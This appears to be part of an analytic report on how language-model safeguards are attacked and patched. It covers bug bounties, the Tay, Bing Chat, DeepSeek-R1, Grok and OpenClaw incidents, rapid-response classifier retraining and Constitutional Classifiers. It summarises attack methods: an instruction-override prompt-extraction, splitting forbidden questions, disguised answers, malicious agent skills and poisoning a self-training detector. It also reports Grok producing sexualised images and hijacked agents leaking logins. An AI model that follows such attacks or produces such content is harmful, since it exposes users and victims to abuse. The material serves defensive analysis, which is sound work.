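Before Fable 5's launch, bug bounty participants spent over 1,000 hours attacking its safeguards, and Anthropic said that none of its testers had found a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same small chance of producing one, 1,000 hours without success would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes over 330 hours on average. But total hours overstate how much was tried when the work is split among many people, because 100 people who work ten hours each mostly repeat the same early steps.

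Bounties also define in advance what counts as success, which is otherwise easy to dispute. In June 2026, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. As Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests, and its answers would be easy to mistake for Fable 5's. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and a fixed set of questions would have left less to argue about.

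### Attackers who don't enter

Contest results could overestimate or underestimate the danger from criminals, because competitors and criminals have different incentives. A contest rewards breaking many scenarios, and participants can switch to another model when one is difficult. A criminal who wants one company's customer records may keep attacking the same system for months. But he risks prosecution and the loss of his accounts, while contestants have permission to try as often as they like.

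Prizes may also discourage participants from sharing their best ideas during a contest, whereas attackers on forums do share theirs. Contests show how widely one person's attack can work across models, but probably show less about what people achieve by working together.

Bounties reveal only the attacks that people choose to report. Someone who can earn more than $50,000 from a jailbreak, or who wants to keep using it, has good reason not to report it. If a reward goes unclaimed, the developer can't tell whether nobody has found an attack or somebody is keeping one secret.

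Most systems are never tested in a contest. Published contests cover well-known models, often with support from the models' developers. The garden-supply company could look up how its chatbot's underlying model performed, but the organisers won't have tested the company's own system prompt or the tools it connected to the model.

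## What happened to systems released with thin safeguards

Contests and bounties mostly cover systems whose developers agreed to a test. Other systems have faced large numbers of attackers without that agreement, and five of them are documented well enough to compare. Tay was Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, and Bing Chat was Microsoft's AI search assistant. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained a photo-editing feature at the end of 2025. OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in the two-week test described earlier, spread quickly in early 2026.

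Every one of these systems reached the public without some safeguard that it soon turned out to need, but not all of them had thin safeguards in the strict sense. Microsoft had put filters on Tay, for example. The closest match to the strict sense is a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 that a company runs with only a system prompt.

| System and release | First documented failure | Who applied the pressure | What was missing | What the operator changed | Did the change hold? |
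|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Within 16 hours | Twitter users, some of them coordinated | Protection against users who fed it abuse to repeat | Took it offline | Yes, apart from a brief accidental return |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | The next day | A student, then journalists and curious users | Stable behaviour in long conversations | Capped the length of conversations | Mostly, at a cost to ordinary users |
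| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Within two weeks | Security researchers | Refusals that withstand known jailbreaks | Released newer versions | No, known jailbreaks still worked |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Within two days | Huge numbers of ordinary X users | Refusal to undress real people | Added restrictions in several stages | Partly |
| OpenClaw, November 2025, popular from January 2026 | Within days of becoming popular | Security researchers and criminals | Safe default settings and checks on add-ons | Fixed flaws and scanned add-ons | Partly, and only for owners who updated |

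### Two early chatbots

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in March 2016 as an experiment in casual conversation. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, partly through a feature that made it repeat whatever they wrote. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. That is about 100 a minute, far more than a person could have checked before they were posted. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

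Microsoft had prepared for some abuse with filters and user studies but overlooked this particular attack, according to its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company already ran a similar chatbot in China with tens of millions of users, so it had reason to think the design worked. But Twitter had a different audience, and the tests did not include enough people who wanted Tay to fail. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online, and it misbehaved again before the company removed it.

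Microsoft released Bing Chat to a limited group of users in February 2023. The next day, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got it to reveal its system prompt by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. Other users found that it could become hostile or declare its love for them in long conversations. Microsoft tested it for a week with people in over 169 countries, then published what it had learned in *The new Bing & Edge*. OnMSFT quotes the company's admission that Bing could be "prompted/provoked" into unhelpful answers. One explanation from Microsoft, reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*, was that very long chats can confuse the model about which question it is answering.

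Microsoft then limited each conversation to six turns and said it intended to raise the limit. The cap worked because it prevented the long conversations where the problems occurred. It did not change how the model behaved in long conversations, and Microsoft raised the limit only gradually over the following months.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. It came close to the best American models on many reasoning tests and was free to download, so companies began building it into products within weeks. By the end of the month, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested R1 with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, the collection that Hughes and colleagues also used, and reported that R1 had blocked none of them.

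The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI centre, ran the fullest official test eight months later. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a common jailbreaking technique got R1-0528, an updated version of R1, to answer 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

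The centre also tested prompt injection. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

R1-0528, released in May 2025, was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models the centre tested. V3.1, released that August, was less secure, so whatever DeepSeek had improved in May did not carry over.

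TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the centre ran the models from their published parameters instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so the results would not reflect any extra filters on DeepSeek's website. The test is therefore a good guide to what another company gets when it downloads the model and adds only a system prompt, but a poor guide to the website.

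The comparison calls for care because the centre was carrying out a government plan to evaluate Chinese models, and the US commerce secretary used the results to announce that "American AI dominates". The jailbreak test also relied on known techniques, so the 8% for American models does not show how they would do against an adaptive attacker. But the gap is very large, and other tests support the finding. In Google DeepMind's tests with cooperating agents, the much newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted in only 1% of scenarios. Cisco and Google are American companies too, but anyone who doubts their results can download the models and repeat the tests.

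Open weights alone do not explain the poor result. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, and TechRepublic reports that the American models complied with only 5% to 12% of harmful requests. A developer can therefore publish a model that refuses the well-known jailbreaks, although a determined user can still remove the refusals.

NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% after January 2025. If a company put R1 into its product in February 2025, the product keeps the model's original weaknesses until the company replaces the model, which it may not know to do.

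### Grok's image editing

According to The Independent, the Grok case began on 29 December 2025, when X gave users a feature for altering photos of real people. Anyone could ask Grok's public account to change a stranger's photo, and the account posted the result for everyone to see. Many users asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. They generally didn't need a jailbreak, because Grok complied with plainly worded requests instead of refusing them.

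Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. His company xAI (now SpaceXAI) owned X and made Grok. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted over 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from then, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Using two AI models and some manual checks, they conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

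The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, produced a higher estimate. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images and found that about 65% were sexualised, including 101 images of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group applied these rates to the 4.6 million images Grok had made in 11 days and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children.

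The estimate for children is based on those 101 images, and sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group also counted swimwear as sexualised, so its totals do not measure how many images were illegal. The group had been in a legal dispute with Musk since 2023, but the separate count by Conger and colleagues supports the general scale of its estimates, at least for images of women.

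The first public response came from the chatbot. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes a post in which Grok's account said that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Since the account belongs to a language model, the post is weak evidence that anyone at the company was fixing anything. Real restrictions followed later and in stages:

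- On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain features. The number of images fell sharply.
- On 14 January, X said that Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It promised further limits in places where such images are illegal.
- SpaceXAI later extended restrictions to Grok's own app and website, some of them only for users in the UK.

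The second restriction reduced the number of these images posted publicly, but people could still get similar ones. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app and website continued to produce sexual content in private.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photos of themselves and one another, describing the people pictured as friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to having their photos altered. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 two weeks later. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable.

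The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but Reuters could not tell whether anything had changed. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance roughly one time in ten. Grok called a request inappropriate in only seven cases. The other failures included error messages, no response and pictures of different people, which may have had nothing to do with a safeguard.

The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. Competing products already normally refused such requests, so SpaceXAI did not have to wait for new research to make its own system do the same.

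A different weakness appeared in July 2026. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a short prompt, found by the security company Mindgard, that produced nude or bloody images even though it contained no request for them. The prompt had first worked on ChatGPT. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts could succeed, as one would expect from a safeguard that works most of the time. The images were not edited photos of real people, but Mindgard's founder thought the technique could be adapted to make them.

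Regulators reacted quickly at first. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January. Malaysia and the Philippines had blocked Grok but lifted the blocks after X announced its restrictions. Reuters' tests soon showed that a lot still got past those restrictions.

Regulators have taken much longer to reach findings. On 14 October 2026, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law, but it had not yet reached even a provisional view. Ofcom also lacked the power under British law to investigate the creation of images inside the separate Grok app. In December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still described the European case as undecided.

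Ofcom obtained changes without a ruling. It says SpaceXAI limited images of real people in revealing clothing on the separate Grok service around the time the investigation opened. That seems to conflict with what Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January and what Reuters found at the end of the month. The limits may have come later than Ofcom implies, covered only some users or worked unreliably. By October, SpaceXAI had also stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images with Grok.

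Plain requests for such images kept working for at least 30 days, from the feature's release to Reuters' second test. Most of the public images appeared in roughly the first ten days. The length of time a weakness stays open is therefore a poor measure of the harm unless one also knows how many people were using it at each point.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under another name. It suddenly became popular in late January 2026. The owner installs it on a computer or rented server and decides which accounts and files it can access. The underlying language model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, but the owner is responsible for most other protection.

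Many owners set the program up so that strangers could reach its control panel over the internet. By the end of January, Censys, a company that scans the internet, had counted more than 20,000 such installations. Most probably still required a password or token, so the number that anyone could take over was probably much smaller. But researchers found some with no working login, which exposed private messages and the keys to other services.

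The program itself had flaws too, including one that let an attacker take control of an agent if its owner clicked a malicious link. The developers fixed this flaw at the end of January, but owners had to install the new version themselves, as with an open-weight model.

Criminals mainly attacked OpenClaw users through add-ons called "skills", which are sets of instructions and code that teach an agent a new task. Users can download them from a public store where almost anyone could publish. In early February, the security company Koi checked the roughly 2,900 skills then available and reported that 341 were malicious. Many included instructions for the user to install an extra program, which then stole passwords. This kind of attack works even if the language model is perfectly robust, because it tricks the person who installs the skill.

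OpenClaw's developers responded by having an outside service scan skills for malware, which should catch copies of known malicious programs. But a skill can also do harm through plain-language instructions, such as one to send certain files to an outside address, and a malware scanner cannot reliably recognise those. The developers acknowledged that scanning would not catch everything.

### Common ways of failing

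In the Grok case, each request and its result appeared in public, so anyone who saw an image could copy the words that had produced it. The Guardian reports that nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts collected by a researcher at Trinity College Dublin were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, and that users coached one another on how to word their requests. Others traded tips on Telegram, according to Indicator. The method took almost no skill to begin with, and people who copied a request needed none. Once a method spreads like this, the amount of misuse depends far more on how many people want to use it than on how hard it was to find.

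Long conversations caused a different problem. Bing Chat's worst answers usually came after many exchanges, so a tester who sent only single questions would have missed them. Reuters reporters made increasingly humiliating requests to Grok, and it kept complying even after one reporter said that the person in the photos was crying. But Grok should have refused the first request, so gradual steering explains its failures less well than Bing Chat's.

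Several repairs covered only what people had complained about. X's restriction named bikinis, and Grok then produced images of people in leotards. A rule about particular garments is easy to write and announce, but the harm came from sexualising a real person without consent, which can be done with almost any clothing. A list of banned words would not have stopped the July jailbreak, because it avoided naming the forbidden content.

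Some of the most serious failures had little to do with language models. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database of users' chats and secret keys open on the internet without a password. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. OpenClaw's flaw with malicious links was a standard web security problem. Ofcom's investigation found that X accounts without a verified age could in some circumstances still see pornography that X had meant to restrict. An operator that has just rushed to connect a model to its systems has probably made ordinary mistakes too, which attackers can exploit without special knowledge of AI.

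Emergency restrictions also tend to affect the wrong people. Bing Chat's six-turn limit cut off users comparing holiday plans as well as those trying to provoke it. X first limited image creation to paying users, which shut out non-paying users who had made harmless pictures but still let paying users generate images that undressed strangers. The law firm Crowell & Moring records the accusation that X was "monetizing abuse".

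Such measures can still be reasonable for a few days, as long as the operator doesn't treat them as the repair. An operator can apply them within hours, without understanding the attack, and even the paywall greatly reduced the number of images.

The last weakness is understaffing. Vergnolle, relying on internal documents reported by the Washington Post, writes that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users late that year, or about 28 million for each member of a team of three. Working eight-hour shifts, three people would have needed 51 days to look at every image from the nine-day flood for one second each.

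No operator would check images that way, because a classifier could sort them and the team could look at a sample. But a team of three would have struggled to build the classifier, read the complaints and decide what to block in a week. The figure of three comes from a newspaper's account of internal documents, and X probably had other moderators for posts in general.

### Whether haste was to blame

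Hurried releases may explain these failures, and there is some evidence that developers have cut testing short. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Its sources included people who had tested the models. One said that testers of GPT-4 had discovered some dangerous abilities only two months into their work.

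OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be true, because an automated test can repeat a thousand known attacks overnight but does not replace the weeks people need to invent new ones. The article was more about tests for dangerous abilities than the strength of safeguards, so it shows pressure on testing time but not that this pressure led to any particular jailbreak.

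More recently, the UK AI Security Institute was still working on its attack on Claude Fable 5 when the model launched, and it could not check the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. A few more weeks would have given each developer better information, whether or not it would have acted on it.

Of the five systems in the table, OpenClaw fits the explanation best. One developer's project gained a huge number of users in a few weeks, and nobody had time to review the add-ons or make the settings safe for beginners. Steinberger had not planned for that audience, so the problem was more that the software spread too fast than that he released it too early.

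Haste is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's failures, because its later versions did not improve steadily. R1-0528 came four months after R1 and still answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, and V3.1 was even less secure. DeepSeek had time to train its models against well-known attacks but apparently gave this low priority.

Grok's thin safeguards look even more like a choice. X knew about the images within days and competing chatbots already refused such requests, but Reuters could still obtain the images a month after the feature appeared. Fortune (2026) quotes the European Commission's spokesman as saying it was "not the first time" that Grok had produced such output. Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She found that none of X's three annual risk reports under European law had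 assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

Her article is an opinion piece, and the available facts don't show whether the motive was speed or one of the other two. A company in a hurry would skip the same safeguards as one that wants a permissive product. X's conduct after the complaints began is better evidence. A hurried company that cared about the problem would probably have switched the feature off while fixing it, but X kept it available to paying customers.

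Before releasing Tay, Microsoft had built filters, run studies and operated a similar chatbot for a large audience, but users still broke Tay in less than a day. More time would have helped only if Microsoft had used it to test Tay with people who behaved like Twitter's most abusive users.

Attackers also broke GPT-5.6 despite its careful preparation, but this took far more skill than breaking Grok, whose users only had to ask. Experts needed hours to develop a method that worked on GPT-5.6.

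The record also strongly overrepresents failures. Journalists cover a chatbot that digitally undresses strangers in photos, but rarely a bookshop's assistant that runs for a year without incident. These cases therefore cannot show what share of hurriedly released systems fail. Some systems with no reported failures may have had adequate safeguards, and others may never have been attacked.

The bias goes the other way for failures that leave no public trace. Grok's images appeared on a social network, where researchers could count them. If someone had used the garden-supply company's chatbot to extract customers' addresses, the company had no monitoring that would have revealed it, and the attacker would have had no reason to tell anyone. The famous cases are probably the ones that were easiest to see, so they are more useful for learning how systems fail than for estimating how often they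 do.

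## Adding filters and patches after release

X's rule about bikinis was too narrow to fix Grok. Researchers have shown how to build broader fixes within hours, mostly without changing the main model. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that the safety training of models in use often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks.

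In the meantime, operators can edit the system prompt within minutes, but laboratory tests suggest that this gives little protection. They can also switch off a feature, close accounts or send risky requests to a weaker model. They can add a filter before or after the model, retrain an existing filter, or change its threshold, which is the score at which it blocks a message. Filters are especially useful because they can recognise requests that nobody has seen before, and a small one takes little compute to retrain.

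### Building a patch from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the observation that attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers put less effort into finding a perfect defence and more into repairing an imperfect one quickly. Their best method has four steps:

1. Notice a successful jailbreak and save it.
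2. Ask a language model to summarise how the jailbreak works, then to write about 1,000 variants that use the same approach for other harmful requests.
3. Retrain the input classifier on these variants, together with harmless messages from real users.
4. Adjust the classifier's threshold until it refuses about as many harmless messages as before.

Without the last step, a retrained filter could look better simply because it blocks more of everything.

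The team tested the method on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind the same filter, Llama Guard 2. They used six attack strategies, such as escalating gradually over several messages or writing the request in a cipher. For each strategy, they kept an altered version out of the training data. For example, they trained the filter on some ciphers and tested it on a different one.

After seeing one example of each strategy, the retrained filter cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on altered versions of them. Much of this reduction came from the variants. About 12% of all attacks succeeded when the team retrained the filter on the saved examples alone, compared with 1.3% when it used 1,000 variants per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less.

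Peng and colleagues compared this method with four others. In one, a language model wrote text patterns for ordinary software to block. With a single example, these patterns cut attack success more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but they did much worse on the altered versions. An operator could still use them for the first few hours while training a better filter.

Retraining the filter caused only a small rise in refusals of harmless messages. The test may slightly understate this rise, because the training and test messages came from the same collection, which the original filter had probably never seen.

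### Noticing the breach

Peng and colleagues assume that somebody can recognise a harmful answer after the model has sent it. This is easier than catching the answer live, because the check can take more time and resources. But when a system has thin safeguards, nobody is checking its answers afterwards.

The attacker also has the answer by then. Peng and colleagues therefore expect rapid response to work best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, which gives the developer time to intervene. It is much less effective against an attack that needs only one answer, such as a single altered photo of a stranger.

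Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the most detailed public figures on how quickly a classifier can be patched. The company split about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise by date. It trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, but deploying a new classifier could take days, so retraining is only a small part of the time a system stays exposed. Retraining also made the classifier stricter, raising its false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

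Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. If each repair takes five days, the exposure-window formula given earlier implies that such a jailbreak can appear only about once every three to seven weeks without exceeding that share. A month with unusually many jailbreaks would exceed it.

### Attackers who study the patch

Neither test shows how the repaired filter holds up against attackers who can adapt to it. Peng and colleagues wrote their altered attacks in advance, and the people who wrote Anthropic's later prompts were attacking a system without the repair. Adaptive attackers usually do much better than static tests like these suggest, as Nasr and colleagues found with other filters.

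Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works may be able to design attacks that evade it. An attacker could ask a language model for variants of his own jailbreak, assume that the developer has trained on similar ones, and look for an approach that none of the variants uses. The factor of 15 is therefore a better estimate than 240 of what an operator can expect, and even 15 may be too optimistic.

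### How filters go out of date

A filter gets worse as attackers change their methods, even if nobody targets it specifically. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels, which no person checked. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless messages, this detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Having people label every message gave the same 99.7%.

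The method needs an accurate first detector, because a detector that starts with too many mistakes passes them on to the ones trained after it. When the team used only one week of human labels instead of a month, the detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 98.0% without it, with 1% of harmless messages flagged.

It also needs attacks to change slowly, and the data may make them seem to change more slowly than they do. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are copies of 76 texts, each combined with different harmful requests. The team chose how often each text appeared based on its votes on a jailbreak-sharing website, so the detector saw many of the same texts week after week. Against two kinds of computer-generated attack missing from its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers.

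For unfamiliar attacks, the team built a second detector that looks at what a jailbreak does instead of how it is worded. When the model gives a harmful answer, the detector separates the harmful question from the text around it and substitutes ten other harmful questions. If at least five different kinds of harmful answer come back, the surrounding text is probably a universal jailbreak. The detector caught 51% and 79% of the same computer-generated attacks. It runs only after the model has given a harmful answer and needs several extra model calls, so it is better for alerting staff than for blocking messages. But it could supply the saved example that rapid response needs.

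Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who did could send many borderline messages that the detector accepts, and so train it to treat similar ones as harmless.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Rapid response starts from an attack someone has already used, whereas Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* rely on a "constitution", a written description of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones.

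A language model writes thousands of requests and answers for each category. Other programs translate them, reword them and wrap them in known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's message. The other checks the answer as it is being written. After each word or part of a word, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes the threshold.

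Developers can adapt this system without retraining the main model. To cover a new danger, they edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. The list of permitted topics matters as much as the list of forbidden ones because the classifiers learn from it what to allow.

Anthropic measured the effect of each layer of safeguards by replaying a sample of attacks from its first bounty. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The starting figure was low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers. Refusal training, the main defence of a system with thin safeguards, stopped very few of these attacks.

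### Four rounds of attack

In the first bounty, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to get a prototype to answer ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

In one reported attack that first looked like a complete success, the classifier had flagged the answers, but a programming error let the model keep writing for up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words). Ordinary software faults can make a filter fail even when it classifies the text correctly.

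Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, objected that the bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, when a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal a serious gap. The results support him, since over 30 reports contained a substantial answer to the easiest question and four contained one to the hardest.

A later version that needed less computing power stopped over 95% of automated attacks. Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the first question and four got past all eight, after an average of 50 hours each. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* adds that one of the four winning entries used a single universal jailbreak, one was a borderline case, and two used different jailbreaks for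 different questions.

The public did in a week what the invited participants had not done in two months. The public's task may have been easier, because there were fewer questions and an automated grader showed them how close each answer was. Successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question. On seven of the eight questions, the winning answers were less detailed on average than those of an unguarded model, but participants had no reason to improve an answer once it passed.

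Anthropic continued the bounties and in January 2026 published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which compares four designs. In this comparison, a "serious flaw" is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
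|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None with full detail in the bounty | 0.036% | 28 |
| Internal check, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers beat the oldest design mainly in two ways. Some split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in disguised language, which the output classifier missed because it checked the answer without the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. A classifier that processes the question and answer together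 can detect disguised answers more easily.

The newest design first checks the main model's internal activity as the model writes, which takes very little compute. In a month of testing on real traffic, this check passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide. The two stages tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either one.

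Nobody found a universal jailbreak for this design in about 1,700 hours, and the only serious flaw took 30 hours to find. But one flaw in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to rank the design confidently. If it were only as strong as the oldest design, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The reduction in computation is far more certain.

Bounty results may also be weak evidence of how a system would hold up against better-equipped attackers. According to the paper, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The January result predates the publication of Boundary Point Jailbreaking and covers only the attackers in that bounty.

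### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Each day it flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

| Harmful requests per million | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
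|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |

The second row shows why developers work hard to reduce a false positive rate that already looks tiny. The third row describes a service under concentrated attack. The filter is the same as in the first row, but most of its alarms are now real, so an operator can reasonably respond to them more harshly than in a quiet month.

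False alarms also do less damage if the response to them is mild. Reviewing all 5,095 alarms in the first row by hand, at one minute each, would take about 85 hours a day, the work of nearly eleven full-time reviewers. A second, better classifier could sort them much more cheaply. An operator can also let a weaker model answer flagged requests, as Anthropic does, so that a user with a harmless request gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

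### The safety margin

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The classifiers allow a borderline request only if it looks clearly safe.

The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks. A trick that makes a request look slightly more innocent may get an answer within the margin, where answers do little harm, without getting truly dangerous requests through. Anthropic said in June 2026 that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far had been minor in this sense. But Anthropic decides where the margin lies, so outsiders can't easily check whether a jailbreak reached only the margin. A wider margin also annoys more customers, as happened with the cyber classifier that Anthropic retrained while Fable 5 was suspended.

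A developer can release a model before a precise filter is ready by using one that blocks too much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. The company's tests suggested that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

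Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from inside and outside experts. It then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, it announced that in its tests the new version passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained much less.

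The 85% figure doesn't show how well the classifier still stops dangerous requests. Such requests are so rare that the classifier could start missing most of them without visibly changing the total. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no miss rate for either version.

Starting with a broad filter makes sense when the dangerous subject is only a small part of what people want from the product. Blocking chemistry would defeat the purpose of a chemistry tutor. The company also has to narrow the filter later. Otherwise the temporary refusals become permanent, and users who need the blocked subject will probably move to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

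### Monitoring and bans in practice

Monitoring can be slower than a live filter, which must decide almost instantly, so Anthropic runs larger classifiers over past conversations to find jailbreaks that the live ones missed. It also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks and stolen account keys. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its filters, so anyone using a key stolen from one of them would be exempt too.

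Operators can also monitor requests, a middle option between allowing and blocking them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic allows, monitors or blocks requests about computer security. One question about a software flaw is usually innocent, but fifty slightly reworded versions in an hour are much more suspicious.

The same reasoning applies to bans. Suppose 50,000 users send 20 requests each, again a million in total, and five of them are attackers who send only harmful requests. With the filter from the first row of the table, about 4,800 harmless users would set off at least one alarm. If the operator banned each user after a single alarm, it would lose nearly a tenth of its customers in a day. If it waited for three alarms, it would almost certainly still ban all five attackers, but only about seven harmless users.

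This assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across users, but a toxicologist will set off the same filter every day, while most people never do. An operator that bans automatically after three alarms could therefore remove its specialist users first. A person should review the conversation before closing the account, and specialists need a way to ask for an exemption. Anthropic has a verification programme for such exemptions in the life sciences.

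Bans work best while an attacker is still developing his method, because his failed attempts set off alarms. Once he has a jailbreak that gets past the filter, he may never set off another. Slower monitoring is then the operator's main chance of finding him, unless somebody reports the jailbreak. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. This shortens the exposure window only if people report the jailbreaks they find.

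### What a small operator can rent or reuse

A small company can't run a programme like Anthropic's, but it can copy parts of it. The easiest step is to add an existing filter. Piet and colleagues found that Meta's PromptGuard caught 86.9% of the 2023 jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless messages. They also compared several tools for checking answers and found OpenAI's moderation service the most accurate, with a false positive rate of 1.14%.

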